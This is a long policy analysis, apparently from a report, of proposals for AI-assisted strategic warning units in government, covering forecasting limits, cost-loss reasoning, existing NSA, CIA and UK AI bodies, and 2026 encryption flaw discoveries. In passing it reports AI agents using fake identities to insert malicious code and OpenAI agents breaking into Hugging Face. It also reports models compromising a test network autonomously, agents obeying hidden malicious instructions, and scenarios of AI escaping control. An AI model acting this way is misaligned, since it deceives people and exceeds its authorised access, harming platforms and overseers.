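The NSCAI's 2021 report has the broadest plan, though it doesn't include a separate warning unit. The commission wanted every American intelligence agency to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Software would process each kind of intelligence, such as satellite images or intercepted messages, and the agencies would join these systems into one continuous pipeline. Reports would go out in formats that other machines could read. The commission gave little evidence that this would allow accurate prediction, citing only "glimpses" from the government's response to COVID-19.

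In the first phase of Balakrishnan and colleagues' plan, American and British agencies would agree on how to record conflicts and then collect more data about them. Some of this data already exists as measurements of weather, share prices and radio emissions. Some would come from less conventional sources, including leaked files and dating apps, which can reveal where soldiers are. The hardest to get would be "mental model data" on what particular leaders believe and how they reason.

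In the second phase, companies would build models of whole regions from public sources, and government teams would build models using secret files on particular groups and top secret files on individuals. An analyst would compare the results. Under the study's plan, these models need not be accurate at this stage, as long as they make the analyst think. That may be fine for brainstorming, but in warning work, ten provocative outputs a day add noise if nobody has scored them.

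In the last phase, a single contractor would combine everything in one simulation and run it tens of thousands of times to see how wars might start. This would require a "standard model of conflict" that explains wars about as reliably as physics explains atoms. No such theory exists. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the causes of instability change over time, which is a reason to doubt that such a theory is possible.

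Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate staffing costs by analogy with new American military space organisations:

| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared data | 40–300 | under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2. Suite of models | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3. Simulation | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

These figures leave out most of the computing. The study cites industry predictions of $100 billion computing clusters by 2027 and adds that even those might not be enough for the third phase.

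Jen Easterly is more concerned with AI as the source of danger. She led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian networks, from 2021 to 2025. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she describes two incidents from that summer. An Anthropic agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into open-source software. A swarm of OpenAI agents that the company was testing broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and took more than 17,000 actions there before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible.

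Easterly wants the government to convene an AI risks council every week, with technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese models. Their classified assessment would set out the most plausible dangerous scenarios, the evidence for and against each, and what to do about them. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. She thinks this could be done without a new agency or law.

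In the U.S. Congress, section 611 of Senate bill S. 4615 would create a task force focused solely on a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's intelligence chief would chair it jointly. The task force would draw up common indicators, coordinate collection against them and develop shared methods of analysis. It could have at most 25 staff, its members would have to meet at least quarterly, and it would expire after five years. The section does not mention AI and calls only for "information technology solutions" that give the agencies access to the same warning data. It also does not specify who would receive a warning. The only report it requires is one to Congress on the task force's own progress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended in August that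 the Senate pass the bill.

Proposals for pandemics and other global catastrophes tend to place the work outside a dedicated intelligence unit. Section 614 of the same bill would require the intelligence director to share anonymised biological data with the agencies that need it and to prioritise tools that detect natural or engineered pathogens early, but it would not create a unit. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes an office modelled on the White House's pandemic preparedness office. It would forecast dangerous AI abilities, talk regularly to AI companies and write emergency plans. The paper works through scenarios in which an AI system escapes control, a foreign government steals a powerful model, and a public model helps someone make a biological weapon.

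| Proposal | Task | Members | Data | Product | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Automate intelligence work, including warning | Existing agencies | Everything they collect | Machine-readable reports and predictions | Analysts, commanders, other machines |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Track conflict risks and explore what follows a shock | Agencies, companies, allies | Public, commercial and secret | Model outputs | Analysts, then policymakers |
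| AI risks council | Assess dangers from AI | AI companies, intelligence and security officials | Incidents, near misses, new abilities | Weekly classified assessment | One White House official |
| China-Taiwan task force | Coordinate warning of an attack | Heads of intelligence bodies, up to 25 staff | Reports on agreed indicators | Shared indicators and methods | Not stated for warnings |
| Wasil and colleagues | Forecast and prepare for AI emergencies | Experts in AI, defence and emergency planning | Contact with AI companies | Alerts and response plans | President and advisers |

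The general case for an AI warning unit has five steps:

1. Catastrophes give signs beforehand.
2. Governments usually miss them because nobody puts the signs together.
3. AI can put them together better than analysts can.
4. A unit inside government can do this better than outsiders.
5. Leaders will act on its warnings.

If any one of these is false in a particular crisis, the unit does no good in that crisis.

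### Signals and noise

Easterly supports the first step with historical examples. Engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986. Bad mortgages accumulated visibly before the financial crisis of 2008, and several analyses predicted that a tsunami could overwhelm the defences of the Fukushima nuclear plant. According to the CIA's director, the system was "blinking red" in the summer of 2001, before the September 11 attacks.

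All of these examples start from a disaster and work backwards, so they leave out the false alarms. Suppose an attack comes in 2% of summers, and a certain kind of alarming report precedes every attack but also appears in 20% of summers without one. A commission of inquiry would find that such a report came before every attack, but a summer with such a report has only a 9% chance of an attack.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this problem famous in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She used "signals" for the clues that pointed to the real attack and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or conflicting material around them. American codebreakers had read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into zones and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight the message looks like a bombing plan, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other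 ports, if in less detail, and officers in Washington took it for Japanese thoroughness. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, she found that other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard.

There is a further difficulty with dangers that could kill everyone. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, an essay for intelligence professionals, points out that we can only study catastrophes that left someone to study them. If *C* is a past catastrophe and *E* is the fact that people exist today, then:

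P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E given C) × P(C) + 1 − P(C)]

If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and people had a 20% chance of surviving it, it would have happened in only about 2% of the histories in which people are still alive. A record without catastrophes is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The first step is probably true of most wars and many industrial accidents. It is less certain for pandemics, where the first patients are often the first sign. Section 614's aim of detecting pathogens early is more realistic than forecasting an outbreak. The AI incidents of 2026 left signs, since Hugging Face could count what the agents had done, but OpenAI took days to connect the signs to itself.

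### Whether anyone failed to connect them

The attacks of September 2001 are the best evidence for the second step. The CIA knew by March 2000 that an al-Qaeda member had flown to Los Angeles, but officials didn't put him and a companion on a watch list until late August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported an "inordinate number" of suspicious people at flight schools in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested another flight student in Minnesota. No one person had all of this information. Russell Travers, an American intelligence analyst, had imagined something similar in *Coming Intelligence Failure*, a 1997 essay written as if looking back from 2001. In his scenario, "the data were there" but no agency had put them in context.

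The 9/11 Commission blamed a failure of imagination, the phrase Easterly quotes, but it also found failures of policy, capabilities and management. The president's daily intelligence briefings mentioned Osama bin Laden more than 40 times between January and September 2001. Davis's view that officials believed the general warning but did too little about it is at least as plausible as the view that they lacked a complete account of the threat. Putting the intelligence together better might have caught the two men on the watch list, but it would not by itself have led to locked cockpit doors.

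The political scientist Richard Betts has made the best-known case against the second step. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts missing relevant data. In a passage Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts says that those who collect raw information have seldom made the crucial mistakes.

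The Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 fits Betts's account. Analysts had the warning indicators but set them aside because of finished intelligence reports that war was unlikely. Similarly, the *New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year in advance and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. The plan was in a single document, so they had nothing to assemble. According to *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, an essay published by the CIA, stereotypes about the Japanese distorted American judgement before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and analysts cannot fully escape such ideas because they get them from colleagues as well as from their own minds.

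Betts's sample is biased because he studied failures, and when an agency pieces together the evidence in time, there is often no disaster to study. Even if he is right that reform can't prevent every failure, it could make failures rarer. Preventing even one surprise in five by piecing together the evidence better would be very valuable.

### What AI would add

An AI system could have compared the CIA's file on the two men with the FBI's reports every night, if someone had let it read both. That access matters more than the quality of the model. Habit, secrecy and legal caution kept the files apart, and software doesn't remove any of these. The intelligence bill has conflicting aims on data sharing. It would give agencies shared access to warning data on Taiwan but abolish the post of chief data officer for the intelligence community.

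Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that generative AI is less prone to human cognitive biases. This is partly true, since a model has no career to protect and no pride in last year's estimate. But a model trained on American newspapers and military reports from before December 1941 would have learned the same stereotypes about Japan as everyone else. The study reports that current systems tend to "fight the last war" in their training data. An agency that trained a model on its own old reports would also teach it the assumptions its analysts most need to have questioned.

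Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest testing a model by giving it what analysts knew before Pearl Harbor, 9/11 or the Arab Spring and seeing whether it predicts the outcome. But language models have been trained on histories of these events, which would spoil the test. A better test would use secret archives on crises that never became public and on periods when nothing happened. Testers could then measure how high the system ranked the important document among the thousands that arrived that week, and how many harmless documents it ranked higher.

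Running several models side by side, as in the plan's second phase, raises a problem that Betts saw in "multiple advocacy", in which rival experts argue before a leader. Non-experts find it hard to judge between experts who disagree, and giving every view an equal hearing strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones. An analyst with one model that estimates 3% and another that estimates 30% will likewise find it hard to judge between them unless each has a record on similar questions.

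AI looks most useful as an inexpensive way to challenge a settled opinion. After the 1973 war, American agencies tried to build a devil's advocacy programme, a little-known effort described in the CIA journal article *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. Israel's military intelligence set up a permanent team for the same purpose, but it did not prevent the surprise attack of 2023. A person whose job is to disagree soon becomes easy to ignore. One aim of IARPA's REASON programme is to point analysts to contrary evidence. A model that does this could be harder to dismiss, though leaders may learn to ignore it too.

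### Inside the agencies or outside them

An inside unit has access to secrets, and some dangers can't be anticipated without them. No outside forecaster could have known about the men on the CIA's list, for example. Insiders can also ask collectors for more information and get decision-makers to listen.

Warning units inside intelligence agencies can see secret evidence, but they are less independent than outside forecasters. Their bosses may be committed to a policy, and secrecy prevents outsiders from counting their errors. Outside forecasters have public records, and AI agents have made their work cheap. But they can't see secret evidence or answer questions that would themselves reveal a secret. Section 615 of the bill would slightly widen this gap in access. It bars people with security clearances from betting in prediction markets on topics where they have inside knowledge, both while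 they serve and for two years after they leave. The rule is a sensible way to stop people from profiting from secrets, but it also removes one way that secret information could have affected market prices.

A warning unit and outside forecasters could check each other with little effort. The unit could send the forecasters harmless-looking versions of its questions and compare their answers with its own. If the unit estimates a 20% chance of a blockade and they estimate 3%, it should be able to name the secret evidence that explains the difference. If it can't, it has most likely convinced itself of something its evidence doesn't support.

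There is a good argument for having a body separate from the intelligence agencies watch for dangers from AI. Most of the evidence is inside American companies, and American law and politics limit what spy agencies may do at home, as Poindexter discovered. The bill would tighten those limits by restricting "national intelligence" to foreign threats, which makes it an awkward basis for monitoring a laboratory in San Francisco. In response to the Hugging Face incident, the think tank CNAS (2026) urged the government to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and to get more information from the companies. A civilian body like this could publish some of its findings, which would also warn hospitals and power companies.

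Easterly's council is somewhere in between, since the government would host it but it would depend on what the companies bring. She points to a group she built at CISA, in which rival companies shared information about cyberattacks. The comparison isn't perfect, because a company that reports a Russian hacking campaign is a victim, while one that reports its own AI agent's misbehaviour may bring regulation on itself. The council would be much stronger if the government also had the sources Wasil and colleagues propose, which don't depend on company leaders and include regular interviews with employees, a hotline for worried staff and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

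Betts would expect any of these bodies to decay. He lists the "atrophy of institutional reforms" among the reasons that failures recur, and the record supports him. The United States closed its National Indications Center in 1975 and abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning in 2011. S. 4615 would abolish an innovation unit that Congress created in 2023. Reorganisation also achieves less than reformers expect. After the 1973 war, one scholar listed six reforms for Israeli intelligence, including a central evaluation unit and more independence for civilian agencies. Betts notes that each had an American counterpart, yet the Americans had also failed to foresee the war.

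### When a warning is worth acting on

Betts repeats a story about a retired official who served in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96% of the time, but his advice was worthless because his two errors did far more harm than all his correct answers prevented.

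The usual rule for such decisions compares costs with expected losses:

act if probability × avoidable loss > cost of acting

Suppose Taiwan could buy an emergency fuel reserve for $2 billion. A blockade would cost $500 billion, and the reserve would reduce that loss by a tenth, or $50 billion. The reserve is worth buying if the chance of a blockade is above 4%, which is the reserve's cost divided by the loss it would avoid. If forecasters raise their estimate from 2% to 6%, the average saving rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the reserve becomes worth buying. An official who divided by the whole $500 billion would get a threshold of 0.4% and buy far too readily.

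Leaders can also wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study of Pearl Harbor by Blum and Paté-Cornell, treats this as the analyst's central choice. She can alert the decision-maker now or hold off until she knows more, and the answer depends on how fast the crisis is moving as well as on the probabilities. In the fuel example, acting at 6% gains $1 billion on average, after the cost of the reserve. Suppose that in a month the government will know for certain whether a blockade is coming, but a reserve bought that late would avert only half as much:

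- Act now: 6% × $50 billion − $2 billion = $1 billion
- Wait, if a late purchase averts $25 billion: 6% × ($25 billion − $2 billion) = $1.38 billion
- Wait, if a late purchase averts only $12.5 billion: 6% × ($12.5 billion − $2 billion) = $0.63 billion

Waiting is the better choice in the middle case, because the government pays only if the danger is real. In the last case it should act at once. So a leader who does nothing after a warning may be right to wait. A useful warning should include what another month would reveal and how much protection would be lost in that time. Real intelligence is rarely as decisive as in this example, which makes waiting less attractive.

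Besides costing money, false alarms can make later warnings less persuasive. In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did that October, but none came in May. Betts writes that David Elazar, the chief of staff, had taken the danger seriously and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right about the danger, but he could not persuade his colleagues.

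So the fifth step is doubtful, and an AI system that gives earlier warning might even weaken it. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who hear of a danger sooner may decide that it can wait. Betts adds that leaders have little time. Even in a junior post on the National Security Council staff, he couldn't read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

Easterly's proposal for a single accountable official would help with part of this problem, because it would be clear afterwards who had received the warning and what they did. Wasil and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events would trigger an emergency plan, and holding regular drills. For instance, leaders could agree in January to start buying fuel for the reserve if the estimate passes 4%, so that nobody has to persuade them during a crisis. But a faulty model could set off an automatic trigger by mistake, so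 such triggers best suit steps that are cheap and reversible.

The same rule applies to the unit itself. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause an avoidable loss of $50 billion. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance the disaster would give usable warning signs, a 50% chance existing analysts would fail to connect them, a 50% chance AI would succeed where the analysts failed, a 70% chance the unit would have the necessary access, and a 50% chance leaders would act. The product of these five probabilities is about 6%, so the unit would be worth 2% × 6% × $50 billion, or roughly $60 million a year.

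That equals the top of the range for the first phase of Balakrishnan and colleagues' plan and is about a quarter of the lowest figure for the second. The inputs are guesses, and a unit that watched several such dangers would be worth several times more. Still, the calculation supports starting small. A 25-person task force or a weekly meeting would cost a tiny fraction of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for national intelligence in 2027. By the same calculation, ensuring that leaders act would double the unit's value, as would making the AI perfect, but the first may be much cheaper.

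Some of the money for a warning unit might do more good elsewhere, such as in vaccine stockpiles, which work even if nobody foresaw the outbreak. The judge Richard Posner argued in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that believing intelligence can be "fixed" leads governments to neglect other defences, including these stockpiles.

### When the loss is enormous

The cost-loss rule works well for decisions about fuel reserves but badly for human extinction, because the probability needed to justify action shrinks towards zero as the possible loss grows. American agencies commonly value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and the rule would justify spending $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing them.

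Counting future generations leads to stranger results. Bailey considers a future in which humanity spreads beyond Earth and a quintillion people eventually live. If each of those lives is also worth $10 million, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future would justify spending $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The same reasoning could justify reading everyone's messages or bombing a foreign data centre.

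Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, so the result depends on which number the advocate picked. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. One adviser could claim a tiny chance that halting AI research would save humanity, and another could claim a tiny chance that it would let a hostile government build something worse. Both claims produce enormous figures, and the rule favours whoever made the bolder guess.

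Evidence limits how high a risk officials can credibly claim for natural dangers. Bailey cites a 2019 study that concluded, from how long humanity has survived, that the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes is below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. An official who claimed that asteroids had a 1% chance of killing everyone next year would contradict that record, but there is no comparable record for advanced AI.

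Some well-informed people base their warnings about AI on large probabilities, not tiny ones. Wasil and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%. With a probability near that figure, strong measures would pass an ordinary cost-loss test, so the argument should be about whether the estimate is right.

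The opposite mistake is to ignore the probability. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. The cost-loss rule does not support this. A 1% chance of losing a city justifies heavy spending on inspections and intelligence, but only a hundredth of what a certainty would justify, and a war might cost more than that.

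Easterly's central question for her council comes close to the same mistake. The council would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" is and what the government should do now if that story were true. Almost any measure looks reasonable once everyone assumes that the catastrophe is coming. A council that met every week would consider a new worst case each time, and Betts lists worst-case analysis among the remedies that cause new problems.

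Two parts of her plan limit the damage. The assessment would have to include the evidence against each scenario, and most of the powers she would give the White House official are mild. Further testing of a suspicious model costs little, can stop at any time and improves the estimate of how likely the scenario is, so it is worth doing even if the scenario is unlikely. Before taking a harsher measure, the council would need to say how likely the scenario is, how much of the danger the measure would remove, and what the measure itself might provoke.

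## AI units that security agencies already have

No intelligence agency has publicly made strategic warning the main task of an AI unit, though some may have secret units that do this. The units they have announced mostly sift data, buy AI or protect it. The bodies that test AI models for danger are mostly civilian.

| Body | Main job, as far as outsiders can tell | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
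| NSA mission center for AI | Unpublished, probably sifting | Due to be fully working in January 2027 |
| NSA AI Security Center | Securing AI | Running since 2023, future unclear |
| CIA Directorate of Mission Systems and Office of Corporate Partnerships | Securing and buying AI | New in 2026 |
| White House "Super Intelligence Force" | AI policy, which is none of the four jobs | Led by the Director of National Intelligence since October |
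| Pentagon AI Futures Steering Committee | Watching AI | First report due in January 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Watching AI | Testing models and publishing results |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Watching AI | Testing models, publishes some results |

The table includes no forecasting unit. IARPA pays for forecasting research and the CIA simulates foreign leaders, but no American agency has announced a standing AI unit that forecasts events. In August 2025 the ODNI even closed the Strategic Futures Group, the small team that produced the long-range *Global Trends* reports, and accused it of pursuing a political agenda.

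### The NSA starts again

General Joshua Rudd, who took over the NSA in March 2026, told staff in early September that five "mission centers" would replace the agency's directorates. One is for AI, and the others cover China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak reports that the announcement started a 30-day period. According to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), the new structure was due to take effect from October and reach full capacity in January 2027. By mid-September the agency had chosen a head for the AI center but had not named them publicly.

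The NSA has not published what the AI center will do. Matishak's sources say the whole reorganisation is meant to get intelligence to battlefields faster, and Rudd told senators in January that his "first priority is speed". A unit judged on speed will probably concentrate on sifting and tactical warning. It would have little reason to keep the kind of fragment Grabo described, which looks worthless for months until another one arrives. If anyone at the NSA is working on strategic warning about Taiwan, they are more likely to be in the China center.

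Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. It was set up to help companies and government bodies protect AI systems from theft and tampering, and it has published guidance on how to do so. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private firms. Matishak found that the fate of that larger center was still undecided in September, so the future of the AI Security Center was presumably undecided too. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that the agency is discussing model testing with developers (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). Either center or both could end up handling that testing, so the decision about their future could affect the NSA's access to new models.

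The NSA's relationship with Cyber Command is also unsettled. The two share a campus, some resources and a leader, but the command is building up its own AI work. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reports that the command's funding request for one AI programme rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027. The command wants AI that can process large volumes of data, spot malicious activity and respond faster than people can.

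Nakasone gave a good reason for the hurry at a conference in October. When he took command in 2018, an intruder needed hours to spread from one computer to others on the network. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes. Defenders used to aim to notice an intrusion within one minute, decide what to do within ten and act within sixty. A team that met this standard exactly would now finish half an hour after the average intruder had spread. But this is a reason to detect attacks already under way faster, which is a different task from warning that a new kind of attack is coming.

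*Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) reports that Nakasone thought the NSA's overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carries it out. Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, so he is not a neutral judge of a plan to use more AI. The agency's record gives some grounds for caution. About a decade ago, a reorganisation called NSA21 tried to merge the agency's offensive and defensive work, and many current and former officials consider it a failure that added bureaucracy. The agency began another reorganisation, EVO25, around the start of President Trump's second term and then abandoned it. Matishak's sources say that Rudd and Kosiba know the current overhaul will "break things".

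### A buyer at the CIA, a policymaker at the top

The CIA's changes in 2026 were mostly about buying and running AI. Its director, John Ratcliffe, turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure but no longer handles offensive hacking or open-source intelligence. Ratcliffe also created an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for suppliers, and Collins reports that it has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. In NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 2026, the president had told the agencies to buy AI faster.

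Ratcliffe accepts more risk than a warning unit might want. He said a risk-free way to adopt new technology "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). He wants the agency to experiment and correct its mistakes as it goes. That works when mistakes show up quickly, as when software crashes, but a model that puts the chance of an event at 2% when it should be 10% could go uncorrected for years.

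On 4 October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his lead official on AI. Clayton heads a "Super Intelligence Force", named with the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the force's other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. The force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

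Clayton's two roles bring him close to the single accountable official in Easterly's proposal for an AI risks council. He oversees the agencies that collect secret evidence about foreign AI, and he has the president's authority to act on it. But the force's stated purpose is also to keep America ahead in AI, and in September Clayton told CNBC that no American should think a pause in development was a good strategy. He may be right, since other countries would continue. Even so, an ODNI analyst who concluded that the danger justified a pause would have to take that warning to a superior who had already publicly rejected the idea. Betts blamed most failures on leaders who dismiss correct estimates, and Clayton is both a leader who acts on estimates and the overseer of the agencies that write them.

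The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee comes closer to a warning unit, at least in its assigned duties. Congress required the committee in the defence act for fiscal 2026 and gave the defence secretary until April 2026 to set it up. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are supposed to lead it. Its duties include analysing where AI is heading over several time horizons, up to systems that match people at most tasks, and assessing what rivals are doing with the technology. The Pentagon has not published any findings from the committee, so it is unclear whether it is working. The act requires a report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and ends the committee that December, so it will last less than two years even if it started on time.

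### Testing models before attackers have them

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, anticipates threats by giving new AI models dangerous tasks in a controlled setting and recording how far they get. The institute, set up in 2023, is a civilian body but works with the intelligence agencies.

One of its tests uses a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into and take over. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The network's designers had hardened it and planted no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model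 had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

These tests give useful warning without requiring much forecasting skill. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a network by running it, without a base rate or a theory of war. In Treverton's terms, the model's ability is a puzzle. Testers can also rerun the same test on each new model to see how fast the danger is growing. Models took about eight months to go from first succeeding on the easy network to succeeding reliably on the hardest. Attackers often get similar abilities later, once other developers release comparable models that anyone can download and modify. A hospital could use that warning time to replace old equipment.

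The result needs some discounting because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. Success in every completed run is also less conclusive if there were few runs, since ten out of ten would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time, and at $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

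The test also can't show whether anyone will attack, or whom. If a hostile government already has a model this capable, its decision to use it is as hard to predict as any other. A range that the best models always beat no longer gives information about the next model, so the institute will have to build a harder one.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came close to such an attack, though no attacker had sent them. One event can't prove that a 30% forecast was wrong. The centre was also confident that AI would make attacks more frequent, and by November 2026 it was tracking a rise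 in AI-assisted hacks, according to CyberScoop. It seems to have predicted the trend correctly but may have underestimated its speed.

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on these models were about twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. This matters to an intelligence agency deciding whether to let a cheap foreign model read its messages. AI companies reported their recent discoveries about encryption to two bodies, the center and the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models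 thoroughly. That claim gives too little credit to the center's published work, but it is plausible for codebreaking, where the NSA has decades of secret expertise.

### Other countries

Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, where GCHQ, universities and other government bodies study how AI affects national security. France launched an AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in early 2025 under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. It links existing technical bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, and needed no new legal structure. The French design puts model testing closer to the security services than the British one, which may make it easier to share secrets with the testers but harder for them to publish their findings.

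Israel's best-known AI work is searching through intelligence it has already collected. In a joint investigation published in March 2025, the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200 had built a language model trained on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. A model like this could find a mention of an attack plan in old intercepts, but Israeli officials already had the plan for the October 2023 Hamas attack and didn't believe it.

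The clearest examples of government teams that try to anticipate crises are outside the intelligence agencies. Germany's foreign ministry has a data team called PREVIEW, which uses conflict data and statistical models to inform the ministry's discussions of where crises may develop. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, Singapore went further and created a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) programme within the secretariat that coordinates its national security policy. RAHS looks for early signs of all kinds of strategic surprises, including epidemics.

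RAHS is partly based on Total Information Awareness. The journalist Shane Harris, who had traced how that programme continued in secret, described in *The Social Laboratory* (2014) how a senior Singaporean defence official met Poindexter and brought his ideas home. Congress had rejected the approach as a threat to privacy, but Singapore's government had fewer such worries. RAHS is therefore the closest thing to the unit that American reformers want, although it began long before modern AI. Its long life suggests that officials like it, but is weaker evidence that it works. If Singapore published a list of RAHS's warnings, including those about threats that never materialised, that would be a valuable test of the whole idea.

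### A danger found, and what the NSA did next

The discoveries about encryption show what an agency can do once somebody finds a danger. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always been there, and pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). VandeHei reports that Google made similar progress "to a lesser extent", and that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

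The companies told the government, and private talks continued from the summer. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA then asked both companies to stop work on the subject and to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and could not establish whether all the companies complied.

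On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. DiMolfetta (2026) noted the same day, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency had not said whether it asked for a pause. The NSA's statement could be true even if it had, since a request to stop one line of research would hardly slow AI as a whole. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

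The argument for a pause is that China might steal the findings. The companies guard their own research, and a foreign spy who copied it would save years of work. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Anthropic and OpenAI replied that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They added that people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them. Both companies would have reasons to resist limits on their research even if the limits were wise. But they have conceded part of the NSA's case by restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and exact dates.

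The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so a small team reporting to it could give it early knowledge of flaws in systems that other countries still use. But it has publicly urged everyone to replace the affected codes, which would shut out its own eavesdroppers too, so its behaviour so far counts against the most cynical reading.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*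 (2026).

They may be compatible, because a spy can record an encrypted message now and read it years later. A rule named after the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when this matters:

messages are at risk if secrecy needed + time to replace the codes > time until someone can break them

A threat can be years away and still call for urgent action. Suppose an embassy's messages must stay secret for ten years, it needs three years to switch to new codes, and a rival will be able to break the old ones in eight. Every message sent before the switch, including today's, will become readable before its ten years are up. If the embassy switches in six months instead, it will expose only about a sixth as many messages.

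Replacement codes already exist. NIST, the American standards agency, approved them to resist future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, so the new flaws don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

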